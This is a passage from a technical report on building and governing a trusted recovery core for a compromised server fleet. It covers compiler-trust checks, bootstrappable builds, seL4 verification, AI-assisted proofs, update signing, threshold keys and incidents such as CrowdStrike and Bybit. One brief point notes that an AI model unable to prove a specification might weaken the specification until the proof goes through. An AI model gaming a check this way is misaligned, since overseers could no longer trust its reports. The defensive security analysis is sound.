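- Neither T nor the machine running the check contains hidden code that would affect these two compilations in the same way as the corruption in A. T may be malicious in other respects.
- The operator has the right source and build settings, and the program that compares the files is honest.

If these hold, a match shows that A corresponds to s, so reviewers can read the source instead of the binary. The source itself could still be harmful. Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally detect that, because the compiler's makers had intended it.

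A mismatch is harder to interpret. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. The method exposed the backdoor, but a small C compiler also failed to match at first because it mishandled certain numbers and left two bytes unset. Tracing such differences takes time, which an operator may not have during a recovery. It would be better to run the check in advance, fix the innocent differences and store the matching compiler with the core.

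The method's main strength is that the defender can choose T after the attack. To escape detection, the attacker would have had to put matching hidden code into whichever compiler the defender picks. T can be slow, or produce programs for a different type of processor, so an old commercial compiler on a read-only disc might work.

Several second compilers are better than one, provided they are different enough. If each of three compilers independently had a 5 per cent chance of carrying the matching corruption, the chance that all three did would be 1 in 8,000. For three versions of the same compiler, the chance could be close to 5 per cent, since all three might have inherited the corruption from a common ancestor.

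### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach, called a bootstrappable build, avoids inheriting a compiler. It starts from a seed, a binary small enough for a person to read, and uses it to build a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, traditionally started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries, which its developers call next to impossible to audit. In 2023 they replaced most of these with a 357-byte program. According to GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, more than 22,000 packages now trace back to it.

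The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignoring comments, and writes each pair as one byte. For example, the line `58 # POP_EAX` becomes a byte with the value 88, which the processor treats as an instruction to fetch a number from memory. The source of hex0 contains the same bytes as the binary, with explanations next to them, so GNU Guix counts the binary as source. A patient reader can check all 714 digits against a processor manual.

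| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2 | Labels, so nobody has to calculate every jump by hand |
| M0 | Names for instructions |
| cc_x86, M2-Planet | Compilers for small parts of the C language |
| Mes and MesCC | An interpreter for the Scheme language, and a C compiler written in Scheme |
| TinyCC | A fuller C compiler |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | Old versions of the standard compiler, which lead to the current ones |

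This seed is too small to conceal Thompson's attack. Reviewers can, in principle, read everything that goes into the compiler, but they still need to review the source for every stage, and GCC alone has millions of lines.

The two methods also work well together. Wheeler believes that the first publicly acknowledged use of diverse double-compiling outside his own work was on Mes. Developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with TinyCC, and got a bit-for-bit identical compiler each time. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, because the systems shared many components.

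Three related projects have taken the approach furthest. stage0-posix provides the early stages, from hex0 to M2-Planet, and now lists a seed of 256 bytes. Guix builds a full distribution on top of them, but according to *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a 25-megabyte binary of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, still directs the first builds. The 2023 version also worked only on Intel-compatible processors. Supporting ARM and RISC-V, two other processor families, needed extra work, partly because GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V.

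Such leftovers are easy to overlook. Zakaria (2026) used Bazel, a build system from Google, to build tools for the C++ language from the same 357-byte seed. Bazel still ran some steps through the host computer's shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Nothing built from the seed could replace that shell.

The third project, live-bootstrap, aims to build a working operating system from a minimal seed. Guix runs its bootstrap on an existing Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, which controls the hardware and could tamper with any program running on it. live-bootstrap can instead start the machine with builder-hex0, a tiny kernel whose source consists of hexadecimal digits, like hex0's. This kernel runs the early compilers, which build a larger kernel called Fiwix, and the process eventually builds Linux.

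Live-bootstrap is not yet a recovery tool that an operator could just switch on. A developer explains in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that before Linux starts, the only hardware the process can use is the display, and everything else happens in memory. A 2024 copy of live-bootstrap's instructions describes starting without first preparing files on another computer as an unsolved problem. If that computer belonged to the compromised fleet, it could alter the files, so the operator would need to prepare them in advance or check their hashes on an unrelated machine.

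Huberdeau (2026) proposes a shorter route in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*. His compiler, pnut, needs only readable source and a standard Unix shell, and he reports that it can now build TinyCC. A shell is far larger than hex0, so nobody could check it by eye. But several groups have written shells independently, so an operator could run the build in bash, dash and zsh and compare the results. That makes pnut a promising second compiler for Wheeler's check, though in February 2026 Huberdeau was still packaging the process so that others could reproduce it.

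### The hardware underneath

One objection is that this only shifts trust to the processor and firmware. Someone can read hex0, but a processor has to run it, and firmware has to start the processor. Thompson warned in 1984 that malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

The objection is correct, and Wheeler's method is hard to extend to chips. Comparing two files is easy, but no equally simple test can show whether two chips are the same. Chip designers also often can't legally see the full design of the components they buy. Wheeler cites a sabotaged processor called A2, which researchers demonstrated in 2016. Its backdoor needed as little as one extra logic gate, and a single employee at a chip factory could have added it. X-ray imaging may eventually let designers check a finished chip without destroying it, but an operator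 can't use it during a recovery.

Still, trusting a processor is easier to justify than trusting the fleet's compiler. An intruder who stole an administrator's password last month can replace a compiler, and perhaps some firmware, but cannot change the circuits of a processor made three years ago. A backdoor in those circuits would have to recognise a compiler from its instructions and alter the compiler's output without breaking the resulting program. The backdoor might fail if the software has changed since the chip was made.

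An operator can make an attack harder still by running the bootstrap on two machines that have never been connected to the fleet, with processors and firmware from different manufacturers, and comparing the outputs. The attacker would need to corrupt both machines so that they produced the same wrong bytes. The second run adds little work for a core that compiles in hours, and the comparison also catches many ordinary hardware faults.

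But an attacker with a backdoor in the processors doesn't need to corrupt the build. The backdoor could activate once the core was running and give the attacker control, while every binary and hash remained correct. Build checks wouldn't detect this, or a binary swapped after the comparison, or malicious source code that got past reviewers. They also don't cover the weights of a trained model, which have no readable source. For conventional software, they reduce the problem to the source itself, which may still contain honest mistakes.

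## Proving that the core behaves correctly

Programmers usually look for mistakes by reading the code and running it on test cases. Suppose the core must accept only passwords and keys created after a cutoff time, because an attacker may have stolen earlier ones. It compares each creation time with the cutoff, both stored as 64-bit numbers. If the programmer writes "at or after" instead of "after", the core gives the wrong answer for only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible creation times. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. An experienced tester would try the cutoff itself straight away, but would also have to think of every other awkward case before an attacker does.

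Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that every possible run of a program satisfies a specification, which states in formal logic what the program must and must not do. A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

Many of these proofs use statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P is true before command C runs, condition Q is true afterwards. For example, {x > 5} x := x + 1 {x > 6} holds in ordinary arithmetic, because replacing x in the final condition with x + 1 gives x + 1 > 6, which follows from x > 5. But a 64-bit number has a largest value, and adding one to it gives zero. If the proof uses the computer's arithmetic, the checker will reject the statement until its author rules out this case.

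For a program that runs indefinitely, the author looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every operation preserves. The invariant then stays true no matter how many operations an attacker triggers or in what order.

### A rule for rejoining the fleet

Consider a core that decides which restored machines may rejoin the fleet. It stores the set J of machines that have rejoined, a signed list L of approved software hashes, and a cut-off time t. For a machine m, h(m) is the hash in its attestation and k(m) is the time of issue of its credentials. The specification is one line:

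for every machine m in J, h(m) ∈ L and k(m) > t.

The core has three operations.

- *Admit* verifies a machine's attestation, checks that h(m) ∈ L and k(m) > t, and adds the machine to J only if everything is in order.
- *Remove* takes a machine out of J.
- *Update* replaces L with a newer signed list.

J starts empty, so the rule is true at first. Admit preserves it because it checks both conditions, and Remove preserves it because the remaining machines still satisfy them. Update can break the rule because, if the operator finds a flaw in version 7 and signs a list without that version, the machines running version 7 are still in J.

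The designer could make Update also remove vulnerable machines already in service, which might shut down half the fleet at once. Alternatively, the rule could apply only at admission, which would leave those machines running. Tests could easily miss this problem, because each operation does what its programmer intended. Attempting a proof reveals it before anyone relies on the core.

A successful proof covers repeated requests, malformed messages and every possible order of events. So a mistake in the core's code can't let a machine rejoin with an unlisted operating system or an old stolen password.

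But the proof takes L and t as given. If a listed version contains the flaw the attacker used, the core will readmit two thousand vulnerable machines without breaking the rule. If the attacker still controls the service that issues credentials, a date after t doesn't show that a credential is trustworthy. And h(m), like any startup attestation, doesn't reflect a break-in that happens after startup.

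A core that never admits any machine also satisfies the rule. The designer could exclude this case by requiring every qualifying machine to rejoin within ten minutes. The proof then has to assume that the network delivers messages, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

The operator wants the fleet to be healthy, but "healthy" has no agreed formal definition. A fleet of agents with poisoned memories could still run only listed software and answer every request within a second, so those two checks aren't enough to define it. Requiring the agents to answer as they did before the attack doesn't work either, since some answers should change after a repair. Proving anything useful about a neural network's behaviour is a separate and harder problem. A realistic aim is to prove the rule for rejoining and use other evidence to judge the fleet's health.

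### The seL4 microkernel

The best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel stays small by handling only basic tasks, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and other services run as separate programs with limited access.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, a more detailed version adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what the computer runs. The paper then proves refinement, meaning that every step a more detailed version can take corresponds to a step the more abstract version allows.

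In a refinement proof for the rejoining rule, the abstract version has a set J, while the C program might store the same machines in an array, with a counter n. The two states match if the first n entries of the array are exactly the members of J. To admit a machine, the program writes it into the next entry and adds one to n, after which the states match again. But if the array has only 2,000 entries, a program that doesn't check for space will write the 2,001st machine over whatever is stored beyond the end. The states then no longer match, so the author can't finish the proof until the program handles a full array.

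| Part of the seL4 project in 2009 | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof, including libraries | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work | About 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |
| Estimated proof work for a similar new kernel | 6 person-years |

The proof covers about 7,500 lines of the C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It was worth doing even though people had already used the code. Student projects and work on porting the kernel to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security flaw. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to mean "no interrupt", but one line of code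 checked for zero instead.

Later proofs show that the kernel stops programs from changing each other's data, taking each other's resources or reading each other's secrets without permission. On some processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so a corrupted compiler couldn't alter the kernel unnoticed. The seL4 project reports that verified code has had no functional-correctness defects since 2009, although developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it.

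That is the developers' own record, but it is consistent with a result they cite about CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. Outside researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert with random programs. Its 2011 development version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong translations.

A proof shows only that the code matches its specification, including any mistakes in it. Klein and colleagues accept this, but point out that their abstract specification uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of an array. The limitation matters less for the rejoining rule, which is one line that any operator can read and argue about.

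### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on. Three of them are awkward for a recovery core.

The proofs assume that the processor works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. They also rely on a few hundred lines of assembly code and on correct cache management, both of which developers check by review and testing.

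*Boot code.* The proofs begin once the kernel is in memory and in a sound initial state. About 1,200 lines of code that put it there are unverified. This matters more for recovery than for most uses, because a core does its most important work just after a forced restart. The code also needs adapting for servers. Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality explains in an abstract for seL4's annual summit (seL4, 2026) that, on Intel-compatible machines, the boot code is written for an older processor mode than the one server firmware sets.

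*Direct memory access.* The proofs assume that no network card, disk or accelerator overwrites the kernel through direct memory access. Verified drivers would help, but a proof about a driver is only as reliable as its model of the device. At the same summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois described verifying an existing network driver against a device model his team had reconstructed from the manufacturer's datasheet. Liam Murphy of the University of New South Wales warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete.

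An AI server with eight accelerators is therefore a poor place to rely on these proofs. A separate control board with one network connection and few other devices would come much closer to meeting their assumptions. It could also use a single processor core, which avoids seL4's unverified multicore support.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers.

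| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and other services | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The last row is impressive because the researchers searched for more than eight months and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

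Three of the 11 bugs in the connecting code were in the part that restores a server after a crash. In one, the program erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. In another, a temporary error in opening the backup made the server behave as if no backup existed. It then answered requests as though earlier operations had never happened. A recovery core could fail the same way if it couldn't open its list of revoked credentials and carried on with an empty one.

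A subtler bug was in the specification of IronFleet, one of the three systems. IronFleet detects repeated requests so that it doesn't carry them out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the safeguard. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this property. A core with the same gap could restart a healthy server twice because of a duplicated network message.

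Two of the tool bugs could let incorrect programs pass verification, which is a good reason to check the final proof with a second, independent checker.

The study covers only three prototypes and focuses on the connecting code and specifications, so it may undercount bugs elsewhere. But its results match experience with seL4, where defects occur in parts the proof does not cover. Those parts therefore need the most testing. The researchers' testing tools, which target them, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

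### AI models that write proofs

The effort needed to write proofs has been the main reason to verify only very small programs. AI models could reduce that effort, and proofs are unusually safe to accept from an unreliable model because a proof checker examines every step. A mistaken or malicious model can waste time but can't easily get a false proof accepted.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses small language models trained on existing seL4 proofs. The model generates possible next steps from the current state of a proof. The system runs each step in the theorem prover, discards states for which it finds a counterexample, and continues from the most promising ones. If the search fails, it passes the remaining goals to Sledgehammer, a conventional automatic prover.

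The system proved 77.6 per cent of the test theorems, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sledgehammer alone and 7.8 per cent for the best earlier method based on a language model. It did much worse on hard theorems, proving about 20 per cent of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2 per cent of the lines in the human proofs.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system cuts the work of writing proofs by about 80 per cent when a person supplies the beginning of each proof. This figure is a misleading measure of labour because it weights one-line and hundred-line proofs equally. It is also barely higher than the 77.6 per cent of theorems that the system proved without help. Even when given the first 90 per cent of each human proof, the system completed only 86 per cent of the theorems.

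If effort were proportional to lines of proof, a saving of 36.2 per cent would reduce seL4's 11 person-years to about seven. The real saving might be smaller, because the test supplied every theorem statement. In the first stage of the original seL4 proof, 80 per cent of the work went into establishing invariants, which included finding out which ones to prove.

However, models are improving quickly. DeepSeek v3.2, a general-purpose model, proved 5.5 per cent of a 200-theorem sample on its own and 52 per cent when given search, similar proofs to consult, and Sledgehammer. The specially trained system proved 70 per cent of the same sample. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

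Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a more ambitious use. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote both the theorem statements and the proofs for a cryptographic protocol, mostly on their own. This is a company's account of its own project, and a protocol is easier to describe than an operating system. The company told the models not to change definitions or theorem statements without explicit instructions. The same precaution would suit a core, because a model that couldn't prove the rejoining rule might otherwise weaken the rule until it could.

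### Cheaper proofs and riskier code

AI models also make unproved code more dangerous, though good measurements are scarce. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation says in a seL4 summit abstract that AI code analysis went from an annoyance in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to prove the code correct. An attacker could use the same method by trying to prove a target's code correct and studying where the proof fails. Neither source gives figures.

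A rough calculation shows why the two trends reinforce each other. It assumes, as before, one flaw per 10,000 lines, and adds a fixed chance that attackers find each flaw. The table gives the chance that they find at least one flaw in 23,000 unproved lines, the size of CIDER's code on the device, and in the 2,000 lines that might remain unproved if a proof covered the rest.

| Unproved code | If attackers find 2% of flaws | If attackers find 20% of flaws |
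|---|---|---|
| 23,000 lines | 4.5% | 37% |
| 2,000 lines | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The proof lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points when attackers find few flaws, and by 33 points when they find ten times as many. These figures rest on invented inputs, but the benefit of proof grows with attackers' skill over a wide range of input values. The cost of proof is also falling.

If a model can verify 100,000 lines of code overnight, there is less reason to limit a core to 10,000. The proved code can then be somewhat larger, but the specification and the unproved code should still be kept small. People have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want, and more features make it longer. New features can also interfere with old proofs. When Klein and colleagues added a feature that changed less than 5 per cent of seL4's code, it broke several invariants, and verifying the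 code again took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. More devices bring more drivers and more assumptions about hardware, and writing more proofs doesn't remove those assumptions.

Operators also have to update the proof when they repair the core during a recovery. For seL4, adding a simple new operation took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. A week is a long time for a fleet to be offline. An AI model might adjust the proof in hours, but the operator would need a model that still works after the compromise, along with clean copies of the proof, the specification and the checker.

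## Storing, updating and authorising the core

An operator who has built and checked a core may not need it for years. Meanwhile, somebody has to store it, update it as hardware changes, and control who can use it. Each of these jobs gives people power over the core, so an attacker who steals their credentials could compromise it without finding a flaw in its code.

An attack in March 2026 on Stryker, a US medical technology company, shows why putting the core on another server is not enough. The attackers used Microsoft Intune, a service that lets administrators manage and erase a company's computers and phones. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who said the attackers had taken over one administrator's account and used it to create a more powerful one. They needed no malware, because Intune could already erase the devices.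 The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, a figure that comes only from them. A recovery core managed through the same administrnators' accounts would have been just as easy to erase.

A separately maintained core therefore needs its own version of several things:

- Credentials. The core's administrators have accounts in a directory that the fleet's administrators can't change.
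- Staff. Nobody can alter both the core and the fleet alone, so one stolen laptop or one bribe is not enough.
- Build machines. The computers that compile the core never run the fleet's software or accept its passwords.
- Storage. The fleet may send new copies to the store, but it can't change or delete the ones already there.

### Disconnected and isolated stores

Companies that prepare for ransomware, which encrypts data until the victim pays, already build something similar to a trusted core. TechTarget's *Data lakehouse ransomware recovery strategies for AI* describes an isolated recovery environment, where staff restore systems and test them before reconnecting them. The environment has its own identity and network services, so restored machines don't have to rely on a compromised server to identify users or locate other machines.

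| | Physically disconnected | Logically isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An attacker has to reach the building, the staff or the disks they carry in | An attacker who can change the network's access rules may get in remotely |
| Speed | Recovery can take days | Faster |
| Cost | Dedicated hardware and staff | Cheaper to run |

The best way to store the core depends partly on its size. Model weights can take up terabytes, according to a RAND report on protecting them from theft (2024). RAND also notes that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. That limit doesn't apply to a stored copy, because it serves no customers. But copying two terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes almost four and a half hours, and a company may save new weights every week.

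A sensible compromise is to keep the core's code, its keys and a list of hashes physically disconnected, and to put most copies of the weights in a logically isolated store. The hashes will reveal tampering but can't restore the weights, so the operator also needs at least one disconnected copy.

TechTarget recommends storage where files can't be changed or deleted once written. This protects a good copy from a later attack, but it also preserves any copy made after the attacker got in.

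### Why the core needs updates

A core from 2023 may have no driver for a network card bought in 2026, so it can't reach the machines it should restore. It may also contain a flaw that attackers have since discovered, and any model inside it becomes outdated as their methods change. Keys go out of date as well. Microsoft warned that the certificates most Windows devices use to check their startup software would begin to expire in June 2026. Devices without the replacements still start, but they can't verify software signed only with a new key.

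However, each update could introduce an attacker's malicious code or a developer's mistake. Windows has a recovery environment, a small separate system for repairing a computer that won't start. Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835* (2025) acknowledges that a security update stopped USB keyboards and mice from working there, so users couldn't select any repair options. The same keyboards and mice still worked in ordinary Windows, so most people had no reason to notice. Microsoft issued a fix, which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft rushes out emergency Windows 11 patch* calls simple to install for anyone who could still log in, but people who needed the recovery environment often couldn't log in.

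Windows Latest's *Windows 11 October 2025 Update Recovery feature* (2025) suggested replacing a broken Windows recovery environment with a copy from an older installation file. An operator can prepare for a similar failure by keeping the previous core until the new one has restored a test machine of every hardware type in the fleet. The new core should also go through the build comparisons and proof checks again, which is a good reason to update it a few times a year rather than every night.

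### Dividing up the signing keys

A machine must be able to tell a genuine update from a forged one. If it relies on a single signing key, anyone who steals that key can approve any update. The Update Framework, a specification begun in 2009, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys are | What a thief could do |
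|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that machines should trust for every role | Offline | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Offline | Approve malicious files, if the thief also has the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each list of files | Offline | Combine lists from different dates, if the thief also has the timestamp key |
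| Timestamp | A frequent statement containing the hash of the current snapshot | Online | Hide new updates until the other signatures expire |

A machine checks the timestamp, then the snapshot, then the list of approved files. It then downloads the file it needs and compares its hash with the one on the list. The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process uses it constantly, but it is the least useful key to an attacker.

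The framework also lets operators replace root keys without visiting every machine. If the current root list requires two signatures and its replacement will require three, the replacement needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A core that has been in storage for four years can download every intermediate list and verify each one with the keys from the list before it.

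Expiry dates are more awkward for such a core. Every signed list has one, so that an attacker can't keep a machine on an outdated version indefinitely by hiding newer ones. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular freshness checks the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. After years in storage, or during a recovery with the timestamp server down, the lists will have expired, and a machine that follows the specification will refuse the update. The isolated environment therefore needs a spare timestamp server. It also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who sets the clock back can make expired lists look current.

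The framework doesn't cover how a machine gets its first root keys safely. According to its specification, safe recovery is "nearly impossible" if attackers steal enough root keys to sign a new root list, so the number of signatures required matters a great deal.

### Threshold signing

A threshold scheme gives keys to several people and requires a minimum number of them to sign. Suppose five people hold keys, any three can approve an update, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. The attacker can forge an approval by compromising three, four or all five:

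10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The chance of a forged approval is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key.

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder, but it also makes it more likely that the operator can't sign an urgent repair. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had a similar problem in its 2025 election. According to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), three trustees each held part of a key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could read it. The association decided to repeat the election with two of three parts needed and, according to Turner, to give trustees clearer written procedures.

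The table assumes that each holder also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or having lost the key.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a forged approval | Chance that too few holders can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five key holders is better than relying on a single key in both respects. It also prevents any two dishonest holders from approving an update on their own, a protection the cryptographers gave up when they moved to two of three.

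### When the signers aren't independent

These figures are reliable only if compromises are independent. Ronin, a network for moving cryptocurrency, required signatures from five of nine computers called validators. If attackers had an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising each one, the chance of a forged withdrawal would have been about 1 in 30,000. But ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators. Another organisation, Axie DAO, ran a fifth but had temporarily given Sky Mavis access to it. Some of that access remained after the arrangement ended, and in March 2022 attackers used that remaining access to get the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

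In February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any of its signers' keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that they compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the exchange's signing software, and then altered the web page on which signers reviewed transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer but sent a malicious transaction to the signers' hardware devices, and the signers approved it without checking the full details on those devices. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the signers used the same compromised page. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* counts three valid signatures on the malicious transaction.

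If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of compromising software that all five of the core's signers use, the overall chance of a forged approval rises from 0.12 per cent to about 2.1 per cent. Adding more signers who use that software would barely reduce this chance. Signers who work in the same office share other risks, such as a burglary, a fire or a manager who can pressure them all.

The holders of the signing keys should work for different departments, or even different organisations, and keep their keys in different buildings. Before signing, each should compute the core's hash on a machine with different software and compare it with the hash shown on the signing device. At least one holder should also have built the core from source, because otherwise all five could agree on the hash of a malicious file.

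### Going back to an older version

A signature on a software release remains valid after someone finds a flaw in that release. In a rollback attack, an attacker gets a machine to install an older release that was validly signed, then exploits a flaw that the operator has since fixed. The usual defence is to record the highest version the machine has accepted in a counter and reject anything lower.

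During a recovery, the counter can prevent the operator from restoring an earlier release. If an attacker has corrupted releases 13 to 15, the operator will want to reinstall release 12, but the machines will reject it because the counter has already recorded release 15.

The Update Framework avoids this conflict because its counters apply to the signed lists rather than to the software. If the latest list is number 40, the operator can sign a list 41 that contains the hash of release 12. The machines accept the older software because the list is newer. An attacker can't do this without the signing keys, but the operator needs enough key holders to be available during the emergency.

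Another solution is to keep a separate minimum safe version. Machines accept any signed release at or above it, and the operator raises it only after finding a dangerous flaw. If the minimum is 11, machines can return from version 15 to version 12 without a new signature. Raising the minimum should require several signatures, since an attacker who raised it to 16 would make machines reject every good release.

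Attackers can also block updates by raising version numbers so high that every later update looks like a rollback, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. The framework's remedy is to replace the timestamp or snapshot keys through the root role, which makes machines delete their stored version records for both roles. This doesn't work if the version number is kept in a hardware counter that can only go up. The operator then has to rebuild the old software with a higher version number and sign it again, so the core's store needs to include the build tools.

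Release 12 may still contain the flaw that let the attacker in. The approval to restore it should therefore name its exact hash and expire within a few days, and the restored machines should stay off the network until they are patched.

### Could the core cause a disaster of its own?

A core that can rewrite two thousand servers is an attractive target, and a mistake in it could disable all of them at once. A similar failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. Many belonged to companies that run critical services, including airlines.

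Falcon includes a driver that runs inside the Windows kernel and loads early in startup. This helps it catch malware but also lets an error crash the whole machine. The faulty update contained patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern whose definition listed 21 inputs, although Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch did no harm. When a new pattern required a specific value, Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

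CrowdStrike had several checks, but they all missed the same error. Its validation program also expected 21 inputs. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st, and so did the patterns that had already worked on customers' machines. The update was authentic, so a threshold scheme would have stopped it only if the signers had run the new pattern themselves. CrowdStrike classed the file as configuration data rather than code, and had not released it in stages.

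To repair each computer, someone had to start it in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete one file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online after five days, and about 99 per cent after ten. These figures include machines that never crashed, so they are a poor measure of how long the affected ones took to recover.

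The incident is a strong argument for staged releases, which CrowdStrike has since adopted for these updates. If a fault crashes every machine, trying the update on 20 servers first will reveal it after crashing only those 20 rather than all 2,000. Staging is less likely to catch rarer faults. A fault that crashes 5 per cent of machines has a 64 per cent chance of appearing among 20 servers, and one that crashes 1 per cent has an 18 per cent chance. Malicious code can also behave normally until it has reached the whole fleet, so staging doesn't replace the signing and build checks.

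Microsoft is helping security companies move their products out of the kernel, and it has added Quick Machine Recovery, which looks online for a repair when a PC can't start. Microsoft has to publish the repair first, and the tool doesn't return the PC to an earlier version (Miller, 2025, *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*). The tool also depends on the recovery environment, where the October 2025 update stopped USB keyboards from working, although an automatic repair may not need one.

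A recovery core would add to the danger if it sent updates to every machine each day, as Falcon does. But it can stay disconnected until someone orders a recovery. Until then, a faulty update to the core would affect only test machines. The Stryker attack suggests that many companies already have a tool that can erase all their machines, so a core wouldn't introduce that power. A core can be safer than an ordinary management tool if it installs only software approved in advance and rewrites only part of the fleet at a time. A forged order would then cause an outage but wouldn't give the attacker control of the restored machines.

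### Who can order a recovery

After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices or make similarly drastic changes. This is good advice, but the first administrator's account must not be able to create or control the second. Otherwise, an attacker who can create administrator accounts, as Stryker's attackers reportedly did, might supply both approvals.

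An order to reinstall approved software can require fewer signatures than an update to the core, because forging the order does less harm than forging an update and delaying it does more. With five holders, two signatures might be enough for the order and three for the update. On the earlier assumptions, requiring two signatures instead of three raises the chance of a forged order to 2.3 per cent but reduces the chance that too few holders are available to sign to about 1 in 2,000. The holders also need a way to reach each other without the company's email and phones, which the attacker may be monitoring.

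They will sometimes have to act on weak evidence. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, L is the loss from waiting when it is real, and C is the cost of an unnecessary recovery, acting is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose waiting a day would cost $50 million if the compromise were real, and an unnecessary recovery would cost $2 million. The operator should start recovery whenever p, the probability of a real compromise, is above about 3.8 per cent. At that threshold there would be 25 false alarms for every real one, and few managers would tolerate so many shutdowns. An attacker could also trigger alarms to keep the fleet offline.

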